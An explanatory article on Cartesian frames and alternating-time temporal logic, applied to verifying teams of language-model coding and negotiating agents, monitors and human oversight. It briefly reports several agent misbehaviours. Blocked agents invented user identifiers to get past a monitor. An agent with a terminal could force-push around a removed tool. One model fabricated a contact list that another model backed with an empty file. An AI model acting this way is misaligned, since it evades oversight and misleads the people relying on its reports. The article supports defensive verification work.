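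At the doorway, robot a can ensure {neither, only a} by going, which prevents {only b}, and {neither, only b} by staying, which prevents {only a}. There is no set that a can both ensure and prevent, so a controls nothing. Together, the two robots control every property that isn't settled in advance. If we also record the robots' actions in each world, a controls whether it tries to cross. What an agent controls thus depends on how finely we describe the worlds.

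The theory also defines what an agent can *observe*. An agent can observe whether S holds if, for any two of its options x and y, it also has the option "if S, then x, otherwise y", which gives the same result as x in worlds inside S and as y in worlds outside S. Robot a can't observe b's action, because its only options are going and staying. If b chooses first and a sees the choice, a's frame has two more rows, "copy b" and "do the opposite of b". Robot a then controls whether one of the robots gets across.

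Garrabrant proves that an agent can't observe anything it controls, provided that at least one environment is possible. Suppose that in some environment, option x leads into S and option y leads out of it. If the agent could observe S, it would also have the option "if S, then y, otherwise x". In that environment, this option would lead out of S if it led into S, and into S if it led out, which is impossible. So if an agent can observe S, its choice never affects whether S holds.

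### Controlling one robot or both

In the *sum* of two frames, a single agent chooses which of two roles to play. In *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant gives the example of Rebecca, who can either consider her next chess move or put her plate on the chess board and have lunch. The agent in the sum can take any option from either role. Each environment of the sum is a pair of environments, one for each role the agent might play.

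In the *tensor*, one agent chooses for both roles at once. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* describes it as an AI supervisor that controls two robots simultaneously. Its options are all pairs (x, y) of an option for each robot. An environment of the tensor consists of two functions. One, h, turns each option y of the second robot into an environment for the first, and the other, g, turns each option x of the first into an environment for the second. Both ways of calculating the world must agree:

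x · h(y) = y · g(x) for all x and y.

At the doorway, only one pair of functions satisfies this. If both robots go, the result must be *neither*, because a's frame allows *only a* or *neither* and b's frame allows *only b* or *neither*. So b's going must appear in a's frame as "b goes", and the other entries follow in the same way. The tensor is exactly the pair's frame.

| Agent | Options | Smallest sets it can ensure |
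|---|---|---|
| robot a | 2 | {neither, only a} and {neither, only b} |
| supervisor that takes over one robot (sum) | 4 | {neither, only a} and {neither, only b} |
| supervisor that controls both (tensor) | 4 | {neither}, {only a} and {only b} |

A supervisor that can take over only one robot gains nothing here, because it can ensure only what that robot could ensure alone.

The tensor makes sense only for agents that don't overlap. If one agent can ensure S and the other can prevent it, no environment satisfies the equation, because the same world would have to be both inside and outside S.

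### Commitments and team members

In *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents*, Garrabrant distinguishes two ways one agent can be part of another. An *additive subagent* has fewer options but faces the same environments, like an agent that has made a commitment. If a's programmer makes it always go, its frame shrinks to the row (only a, neither).

A *multiplicative subagent* chooses one part of a larger agent's action, like a player in a football team. If each of the team's options is a pair (x, y), the player chooses only x, and y becomes part of the player's environment. Robot a is a multiplicative subagent of the two robots together because b's action is a column in a's frame. Garrabrant describes such an agent's options as less refined, since each leaves open what the rest of the team does.

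Every subagent relation combines the additive and multiplicative kinds. In Garrabrant's example, a group of children decides whether to play baseball or football against another group. The group that has chosen football is an additive subagent of the undecided group, and Alice the football player is a multiplicative subagent of the football team.

A modeller can't always reassemble an agent by adding up its committed versions. The sum of "a always goes" and "a always stays" has four environments, since b may respond differently to each:

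| | b always stays | b always goes | b copies a | b does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a goes** | only a | neither | neither | only a |
| **a stays** | neither | only b | neither | only b |

This is the game in which b sees a's choice first. Robot a's real frame contains only the first two columns, because simultaneous choice rules out the others. Garrabrant therefore defines additive subagents through *sub-sums*, which omit some of the sum's environments but keep enough to recover each part.

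### Why the members' frames don't determine the team's

The tensor can also contain too many environments. Rohin Shah's summary of the theory in the Alignment Newsletter illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who can each press a big red button. The worlds record only whether somebody has pressed it. Alice's frame is:

| | somebody else presses | nobody else presses |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice presses** | pressed | pressed |
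| **Alice doesn't press** | pressed | not pressed |

Bob's frame is the same. If nobody else can reach the button, the team has one environment and can ensure that the button stays unpressed. If Charlie can also reach it, the team can no longer ensure this, but Alice's and Bob's frames don't change. Since the members' frames are the same in both teams, we can't calculate from them which team we have. The tensor allows for both cases, with one column where the button stays unpressed if neither Alice nor Bob presses it and another where somebody else presses it anyway.

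Recording who pressed the button solves the problem, because Alice's frame then shows whether Charlie can press it. Garrabrant gives a larger example in which Jack, Kate and Luke vote on whether to have a party. If the worlds list everyone who voted in favour, there are 256 candidate pairs of functions for the tensor of Jack's and Kate's frames, but only two satisfy the equation, one for each way Luke can vote.

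If the worlds record only whether the party takes place, the tensor has six different columns, even under simple majority rule. Some of these columns describe a different voting system, in which a coin toss may make one of the three a dictator. Jack's frame is the same under both systems. Under majority rule, Jack and Kate can ensure the party by both voting for it, but in this tensor they can't, because Luke might be the dictator. A designer who combines separate descriptions of components can therefore miss outcomes that the components can guarantee together.

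### One agent with several hands

A robot with two arms can perform two actions in the same step, and a common approach is to model each arm as an agent. Boutilier and Brafman treat an agent with several *actuators*, the parts with which it acts, in the same way as a team. Their planner assumes a central controller, which is natural for two arms run by one program, but separate robots need a way to communicate with the controller and a reason to obey it.

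The device gives correct results for the coalition of both arms in a model with full observation and fixed strategies, but claims about a single arm can be misleading. In the example of the table loaded with blocks, the left arm can't guarantee that the blocks stay on, because the right arm might lift when the left doesn't, or the reverse. But the right arm isn't an opponent, and the robot can guarantee that the blocks stay on by lifting both sides.

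Claims about responsibility can go wrong too. If both arms push a vase off a table and either push would have been enough, neither arm is passively responsible, because the other arm's push would still have knocked the vase off. The robot as a whole is passively responsible, since it could have kept both arms still.

It also matters that one program makes both choices when those choices are random. Two arms controlled by one program always have a shared coin, which the robots at the sliding door needed to be sure of success. A model that makes the arms randomise separately can therefore underestimate what the robot can do.

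The robot may also be unable to combine its arms' actions freely. Suppose each arm can hold nothing, a 5 kg box or a 10 kg box, but the robot can carry only 10 kg in total. Three of the nine combinations are impossible, so the arms aren't independent. With Cartesian frames, the modeller can start from the robot's six possible combinations and then *externalise* the left arm's load, which means making it part of the environment. The three left loads become the environments, and the remaining agent chooses an allowed right load for each, which gives it 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 options. This fits a robot that always knows one arm's load when it chooses the other's.

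Shah describes a similar division within one person. Alice decides whether to cook or eat out, and then chooses a recipe or a restaurant. If we externalise the first decision, the remaining agent must have a recipe ready in case Alice cooks and a restaurant in case she eats out.

Modelling the arms as separate agents can also understate what the robot knows. If only the left hand has a touch sensor, a uniform strategy for the right arm can't use the sensor's reading, although the robot can. The designer should therefore give both arms all of the robot's observations, so that the coalition behaves like one agent.

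The designer should not let one of a robot's arms respond in the same step to what the other finds. When the robot reaches into a box with its left hand, it knows that it is reaching but not what is in the box, so the right arm's action can depend on the decision to reach but not on the contents. The same applies to a language-model agent that makes several tool calls in one turn. If one action needs the result of another, they belong in different steps.

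### No clock and no model checker

A concurrent game model specifies what happens in each step, but a frame has no steps. In a post on time near the end of the series, Garrabrant treats each world as a complete history and a point in time as a way of grouping worlds. Two worlds are in the same group if they agree up to that point.

In Garrabrant's example, Yosef and Zoe choose a three-digit binary number. Yosef chooses the first digit, Zoe the second and Yosef the third. Yosef's frame has 8 options and 4 environments, and Yosef can't observe Zoe's digit in it because the first digit can't depend on hers. Externalising the first digit gives a frame with 16 options and 4 environments, which represents Yosef after the first move and makes Zoe's digit observable. Garrabrant proves that, in general, an agent never gains control or loses the ability to observe as time passes.

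Frames that cover many steps can be very large, because every option is a complete plan. If the worlds are ten-step runs of the doorway, robot a has 11! = 39,916,800 plans that differ in their results, and each needs its own row. The concurrent game model needs nine entries for any number of steps.

Once the table exists, an algorithm can check what an agent can ensure just by reading the rows. Comparing frames is harder. A *morphism* from one frame to another is a pair of functions, one from the first agent's options to the second's and one from the second's environments back to the first's, such that both frames give the same world. If a morphism exists, the second agent can ensure everything that the first can. Garrabrant knows of no efficient general method for deciding whether one exists and conjectures that the problem is NP-complete. The theory also has no counterpart to model checkers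 such as MCMAS or PRISM-games.

### What the theory leaves open

A frame assumes that its agent can choose freely. Shah points out that we therefore can't apply the theory directly to deterministic physical laws. In Shah's view, the theory describes agency from the inside, once we have decided to model part of the world as making choices. In Shah's deliberately unnatural example, the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and the ice sheets melt or don't. This frame satisfies the definition, and its agent can ensure and prevent things just as a robot can. Shah welcomes the theory for comparing different boundaries around an agent, but warns readers not to expect a method for finding agents inside a neural network.

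Garrabrant regards this generality as an advantage. *Boundaries vs Frames* contrasts a boundary, which divides objects into an inside and an outside, with a frame, which divides the possible states into independent factors. Every boundary gives a frame, but not every frame comes from a boundary. For example, we can describe two light switches by whether the first is on and whether the two match. In one frame based on this description, the agent decides only whether the switches match, although no part of the system corresponds to this agent. This generality is useful for comparing descriptions, but it doesn't help us decide whether a given system contains one agent or two.

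The definition of observing can also seem odd, because it implies that an agent with complete control can observe nothing and a powerless bystander can observe everything. Garrabrant answers that "observing" here means being able to make one's choices depend on a fact. A bystander with one option satisfies this trivially, and an agent with complete control could respond to observing any fact by making that fact false.

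Garrabrant also notes that the theory describes what agents could do but not what they should do, because it doesn't include preferences. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild leave probability and utility to later work. The theory also assumes a fixed set of possible worlds, which fits badly with agents that haven't yet worked out the logical consequences of what they know. Garrabrant calls this a major open problem.

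When specifying software, it is usually most useful to separate agents by which decisions are made together. If one program chooses several actions together from the same information, those actions belong to one agent. Two copies of the program on separate robots are two agents if they choose separately. Once this is settled, the designer can list the agents in a concurrent game model, which represents the same guarantees as a frame more compactly and works with existing tools. Frames are more useful earlier, when the designer is still deciding whether to treat a controller, its arms or a whole team as the agent.

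## Applying the methods to language-model agents

A *language-model agent* is a program in which a language model repeatedly plans, calls a tool such as a file editor, and reads the result. Teams of such agents are most common in software development. Organisations in other fields seldom connect several agents by design, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government. Coding agents submit their changes to a shared program as *pull requests*, which maintainers accept or reject. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that 79.4% of 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents were open at the same time as another agent's. Two agents with changes to the same program are therefore an ordinary case, and the case is small enough to check by hand.

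### Two agents and one branch

Agents a and b have each finished a change to the same program. The *branch* is the shared version of the program. An agent that *pushes* takes the branch as it was at the start of the step, adds its own change and writes back the result. In each step an agent either pushes or waits, and once its change is on the branch it can only wait.

The states *neither*, *only a*, *only b* and *both* now record whose changes are on the branch. In a fifth state, *lost*, one agent's push has erased the other's change.

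Without a lock, the server carries out every push. If both agents push in the same step, they start from the same old version, and the later write erases the earlier one. With a lock, the server accepts the push that arrives first and rejects the other because it builds on an outdated version. Either push may arrive first, so this joint action has two possible next states.

| From *neither* | b waits | b pushes |
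|---|---|---|
| **a waits** | neither | only b |
| **a pushes** | only a | without a lock: lost; with a lock: only a or only b |

Git, the usual system for managing versions of code, refuses such an outdated push by default. The version without a lock describes agents that force their pushes or edit files in the same folder.

Nobody can predict which action a language model will choose in every situation, so the game model lets each agent choose any action on its list. If the check shows that no choice leads to harm, the result holds for any prompt and any version of the language model, as long as the agents have no other actions. The two requirements are:

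1. ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ always (no work is lost)
2. ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩ eventually (both changes are on the branch)

To check the first claim, the ATL algorithm starts with the four states other than *lost*. Without a lock, it removes *neither* in round 1, because both agents might push, and then stops, so the claim is false where the agents start. With the lock, no joint action leads to *lost*, so the claim is true. To check the second claim, the algorithm starts with *both*, adds *only a* and *only b*, and then adds *neither*. The claim is true with or without the lock, and the algorithm returns a plan in which a pushes first and b second.

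Two further claims concern a alone:

| Claim at *neither* | Without a lock | With a lock |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ always (no work is lost) | false | true |
| ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩ eventually (both changes are on the branch) | true | true |
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ eventually (a's change is on the branch) | false | true, within two steps |
| ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ always (no work is lost) | true | true |

Without a lock, agent a can protect all work only by waiting until agent b has pushed. If both agents wait, neither ever pushes. With the lock, agent a can push at once. If the server rejects the push, b's change is already on the branch, and a can push again with no competing push.

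Some systems use a different lock, which an agent takes before it starts work and releases afterwards. The first two claims remain true, but agent a can no longer guarantee that its change reaches the branch, because agent b may take the lock and stop without releasing it. A time limit on the lock helps only if a is next in the queue and the server rejects any late push from b.

### Work that spans several steps

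In this game model, a push reads and writes the branch within one step, but a real agent may read the code, work on it for an hour and then write. Suppose both agents read the branch in step 1, a writes in step 5, and b writes in step 9. Agent b's version doesn't contain a's change, so b's write erases a's work even though the two writes happen at different times. To prevent this, a lock must cover the whole period from reading to writing, not just the writing, or the server must compare versions.

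*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) calls this fault *stale generation*. It specifies this and three related faults in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems, and gives an example run for each. Khan also wrote programs to detect the faults, and proved by computer that the programs find exactly the faults in the specification. The proofs assume that a repeated call to the language model returns the same text, which some systems ensure by replaying recorded results.

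A single agent can lose its own work in the same way. Many language models can request several tool calls in one turn, and the surrounding program may run them at the same time. If two calls each read a file, change a different line and write the file back, one change is lost. In a game model, the calls together form one action by the agent, and the environment chooses the order in which they take effect. The agent can guarantee a result only if every order produces it. Another of Khan's four faults, *tool-effect reordering*, concerns this order.

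A check at the moment of writing may also come after the refused agent has done hours of work. *Claim Plane* (2026) therefore makes each agent declare its planned change, which a control program admits or refuses before the agent writes anything. *ATM* (2026) sorts such plans into those that can run in parallel, those that must be combined or run in sequence, and those it must block.

### When the changes conflict

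Even with a lock, b has to combine its change with a's, and both may have edited the same lines. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) replayed 5,936 pairs of agents' accepted pull requests that touched the same source files. Git reported conflicting lines in 1,252 pairs (21.1%).

The game model then needs a state in which b resolves the conflict by keeping either both edits or only its own. If b keeps only its own, a's change is lost, so the first claim is false again despite the lock.

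This may not count as losing work. In a sample of 162 conflicts with 1,469 traceable blocks of lines, the final code exactly matched the later pull request in 49.6% of the blocks, the earlier one in 28.4%, and a simple combination of both in only 12.8%. Maintainers thus often wanted one edit to replace the other, and a designer who defines *lost* as "a's lines have disappeared" would forbid ordinary work. A better definition might be that a test supplied with a's change now fails.

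Making all agents push one after another is safe but needlessly slow, because most changes don't interfere. In replays of 97 repositories, delaying only changes whose scopes overlapped avoided collisions much more efficiently than a strict queue did.

### Turning English requirements into formulas

Designers usually write requirements in English, and translating them into ATL takes training. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (Aruta, Improta and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do the translation. Two experts wrote 1,100 requirements with matching formulas in ATL or ATL*. The researchers trained four small open models on 765 of these and tested them on 218 others. They gave the same test to two larger commercial models, which saw only a few examples.

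The best commercial model, GPT-5.4, translated 85.6% of the test requirements correctly. The best small model reached 84.4% after training, up from 46.3% without it. With 218 test items, the difference between GPT-5.4 and the trained small model could easily be due to chance. A company could therefore run the small model on its own computers to translate confidential requirements without losing much accuracy.

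These scores depend on the grader, because two formulas can look different but mean the same thing. The researchers used the language model Llama-3.3-70B, which agreed with human experts on 81.8% of the translations they checked. GPT-5.4 was a much worse grader. It often rejected formulas that only renamed a statement, and it gave its own translations a score of only 63.4%.

At 86% accuracy, the chance that ten translated requirements are all correct is only about 22% (0.86¹⁰), if errors are independent. Aruta and colleagues connected their translator to the model checker VITAMIN, which rejects formulas with faulty syntax but can't detect when a well-formed formula has the wrong meaning. Errors of meaning can be far more common than errors of syntax. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports an older test in which GPT-4o translated planning problems into a formal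 planning language. The syntax was valid in 96.1% of cases, but the meaning was right in only 24.8%.

Some English sentences also have two correct translations. "Every agent can get its change onto the branch" may mean that each can do so alone:

⟨⟨a⟩⟩ eventually (a's change is on the branch) and ⟨⟨b⟩⟩ eventually (b's change is on the branch)

It may also mean that they can do so together, written ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩ eventually (both changes are on the branch). Without a lock, the first reading is false and the second is true. The test set includes such sentences and counts an answer as correct only if it gives both formulas. A designer can find out which reading was intended by evaluating both on a small example like the branch and asking the author of the requirement which result is right.

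### Repairing a team's protocol

In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the rules by which a team coordinates, and use a model checker to find faults in them. The language model lists the agents, locks and message channels, then writes each agent's part as a program, which a tool translates into TLA+. Wherever an agent has to make a decision, the program contains an either/or branch. The checker explores every branch, however unlikely, just as the game model of the two pushes allows every listed action. If it finds a fault, it returns the run that led to the fault, and the language model uses that run to repair the program.

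Claude Opus 4.6 wrote protocols for 48 tasks, most with three to seven agents. Thirty passed the check on the first attempt, and the others needed at most four repairs each. Twenty of the 29 repairs concerned *deadlocks*, in which no agent can continue. In six cases, a coordinating agent stopped after the expected number of messages, although another agent had to retry a failed tool call and send one more. No check took longer than a minute, although the largest protocol had 7.7 million states.

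Xia and colleagues then ran teams of agents in four set-ups. The table shows the results for agents based on GPT-5 mini, with 432 runs per set-up. In a *livelock*, agents keep acting without making progress.

| Set-up | All objectives met | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| verified protocol in the prompts, and a monitor that rejects undeclared messages and locks | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| verified protocol in the prompts only | 69.7% | 21.1% |
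| a mediator handles all messages and locks | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| a shared chat room | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator prevented most deadlocks, but agents under it couldn't adapt when a tool failed. The clearest evidence for the model checker comes from a separate comparison on 15 tasks, in which only the protocol changed. With unverified protocols, 31.1% of runs ended in deadlock or livelock, compared with 14.1% with verified ones.

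Some deadlocks remained because the monitor doesn't enforce the order of steps. With the weaker GPT-5 nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points in the set-ups that enforced the protocol and by 30 to 36 points in the other two. Stronger models than those tested may therefore benefit less from enforcement.

The checker tests only claims of the form ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ always, which rule out a fault whatever the agents choose. Xia and colleagues don't require that the task always ends, because a reviewer may legitimately keep rejecting work. ATL can express a weaker requirement, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ always ⟨⟨all⟩⟩ eventually (the task is complete). Under this requirement, a reviewer may keep rejecting work, but the team must never reach a state from which it can't finish. TLA+ formulas can't express this because they describe single runs, not which other runs are still possible.

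### Checking messages between negotiating agents

Agents with different owners increasingly communicate through two public standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from Anthropic, connects an agent to its tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), from Google, lets agents delegate tasks and negotiate. Both specify how to exchange messages, but neither ensures that a negotiation reaches a reasonable result.

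Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, add rules for bargaining and sealed-bid auctions. A program checks every message against these rules before the other agent receives it. The researchers ran 30 negotiations per condition with each of two language models. All negotiations under a fixed protocol succeeded, compared with about 97% and 93% in free conversation, a difference of only one or two negotiations. The checks also made the results more uniform for both models.

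The auctions were more informative. Their rules make it optimal for every bidder to bid what the item is worth to them. One language model did so in all 30 trials. The other did so in only one, although its bids were usually close. A proof that rational agents bid truthfully would therefore have mispredicted the second model's bids. In a third task, three agents tried to divide goods among themselves and succeeded in 4.2% of trials. The program checks each message as it arrives, so it can stop an invalid bid, but it can't establish what an agent could achieve over a whole negotiation.

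### Has anyone checked what a team can guarantee?

Dantas and colleagues surveyed 38 studies on specifying and checking the behaviour of language-model agents. Thirteen used temporal logic, usually in forms that describe single runs. Nine relied on informal or mixed methods, such as asking a second language model to judge the result. Four used graphs or automata, four used theorem proving, and only one used a probabilistic model.

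Two of the 38 studies verified several agents together, and neither used ATL. One used a single automaton for a group of manufacturing robots to check how a language model had divided tasks among them. The other, *AgentVerify*, represented the language model as a free choice inside one finite machine.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because none of the survey's eight search phrases includes strategies, games or ATL. A repeat of the search also turned up 11 eligible studies missing from the survey, including the translation study by Aruta and colleagues. Even so, as of early December 2026, there appears to be no published study that checks an ATL-style claim about a working team of language-model agents. The table lists the closest work.

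| Work | What it checks | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Aruta and colleagues | ATL formulas translated from English | a working team |
| *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* | strategies that a language model proposes for a coalition in a given game | a working team |
| Xia and colleagues | protocols that working teams then follow | claims about coalitions |
| Albayaydh and Zhao | messages between working agents | all possible runs |

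One reason may be that designers care most about claims such as "no work is lost", which must hold whatever the agents do, and CTL is enough to express those. ATL is needed when some agents must be able to succeed without the others' cooperation, for example when agent a has to get its change onto the branch whatever agent b does.

Dantas and colleagues also point out that ATL is undecidable for agents with private information and perfect memory, but that result doesn't apply to agents with a limited context. The number of states is a more serious obstacle. The verified systems in the survey handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a software task can take hundreds. The branch example avoids this problem by leaving out everything an agent does between pushes.

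### Open-ended text, timing and forbidden actions

A finite list of actions can describe how a language-model agent changes the branch, even though the model produces free text. The text changes the branch only when a program turns it into a command, and that program can reject any command not on a fixed list. Text can also influence other agents, but this doesn't affect a claim such as ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ always (no work is lost). The game model already lets every agent take any listed action at any time, so the check covers anything a message from a could persuade b to do. Messages do matter for claims about secrets, since a message can itself be the leak, and for joint plans, which a misunderstanding can disrupt.

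Agents that work at different speeds don't act in common steps. For such agents, Kurpiewski and colleagues use a version of ATL* in which events happen one at a time and each event involves only some of the agents. An event can occur only if all the agents involved allow it, and members of the coalition allow only what their strategies prescribe. At the branch, "the server accepts a's push" would be an event that involves a and the server. Two pushes could then never happen at once, so work would get lost only through outdated reads. Unless the designer also assumes that the server doesn't ignore a's push forever, a can't guarantee anything about its change.

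An agent may also try something that isn't on its list. In the runs by Xia and colleagues, the monitor rejected 1,354 invalid attempts by GPT-5 mini to send messages or use locks, and 2,350 by GPT-5 nano. Such a monitor works only if the agent can't get around it. If b can run commands in a terminal, it can type the force-push command itself even after "force push" is removed from its list of tools, so the server has to refuse the forced push.

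Blocking bad actions can also leave an agent unable to finish its task. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service tasks in which a monitor stopped up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks safely and correctly. Blocked agents made up user identifiers to try to get past the monitor. The study used two open models on one benchmark, and nobody has replicated its figures, but the same problem can arise at the branch, where a server that refuses every push makes the first claim true and the second false. A designer who adds a monitor should therefore add its refusals to the game model and check both claims again.

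A monitor can also suggest an alternative. *Agent-C*, another system in the survey, replaces a forbidden tool call with a permitted one. This raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and the share of tasks it completed from 66.1% to 70.6%.

### What carries over to the deployed system

A proof applies to the game model, and the deployed agents may differ from it. A *conservative abstraction* is a simplified model whose errors can't make a false claim look true. For a claim that nobody can cause some harm, the model may include more actions and more possible outcomes than the real system, but never fewer. For a claim that coalition A can guarantee something, only the other agents may have extra actions. If A had an action in the model that it lacks in reality, the proof might rely on it. A game model that gives all agents extra actions can therefore support the claim that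 no work is lost, but not the claim that the two agents together can get both changes onto the branch.

The second claim, like its counterpart at the doorway, leaves open whether the agents will choose the same plan, so the designer might have the server ask agent a to push first. Alternatively, a check can use the choices a particular language model actually makes. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) does this to check probabilistic safety requirements for agents whose choices depend only on the current state. The result applies only to that model and task, so updating the model requires a new check.

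The designer can use ranges for probabilities estimated from an agent's past behaviour, as for the robot that may stall. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines uncertain probabilities with claims about coalitions and finds that this doesn't increase the worst-case complexity of checking. He and Parker apply their ranges to agents in equilibrium as well as to hostile opponents.

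The labels on states can be wrong too. Reid and colleagues describe an incident from 2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and Claude Sonnet then created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days looking for it. If a game model had applied the label "the contact list exists" to every state with a file of that name, a checker's results would have contained the same error.

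### What official guidance asks for

Reid and colleagues list possible controls for each type of failure and leave the choice to the organisation that deploys the agents. The logics can express several of the aims behind these controls.

| Aim | Formula or method |
|---|---|
| check authority at every privileged action | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ always (if an agent has just used a privilege, the person it acts for still permits it) |
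| leave no sub-agents running after their supervisor stops | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ always (if the supervisor has stopped, so have its sub-agents) |
| let a human stop the system | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ always ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ next (all agents have stopped) |
| return to the last good state | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ always ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ eventually (the last good state is restored) |
| keep one client's data from another | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ always not K_other client (the data) |
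| find out which agents caused a result | stit and the definitions of responsibility, applied to a full log |

The formulas about the operator require ATL, because the operator must succeed whatever the agents do. They are also hard to satisfy. If a push takes longer than one step and nobody can interrupt it, the operator can't stop all the agents in the next step, so the designer must decide how much delay is acceptable.

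Reid and colleagues also recommend *structured handoffs*, in which agents pass each other forms with fixed fields instead of free text. In their example, a booking agent stops and asks when a form has no departure airport, but when it receives a plain sentence instead, it guesses and books a flight from the wrong city. Structured handoffs make formal checking easier too, because if each field has only a few possible values, the number of possible messages is finite.

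The guidance distinguishes systems in which one organisation runs all the agents from those in which agents meet unknown parties on the open internet. For the latter, it recommends starting from distrust, which matches a worst-case guarantee. But it is much harder to list what an unknown party can do than what one's own agents can do.

Other recommendations fall outside these logics. The guidance warns that agents built on the same language model tend to make the same mistakes, and cites a study in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Checking a formula won't reveal this, and a probabilistic game model that treats the agents' errors as independent would overestimate how much a second reviewer helps. For human oversight, a checker can confirm that the operator can always stop the agents, but not that an operator with thousands of actions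 to review will notice in time that they should be stopped.
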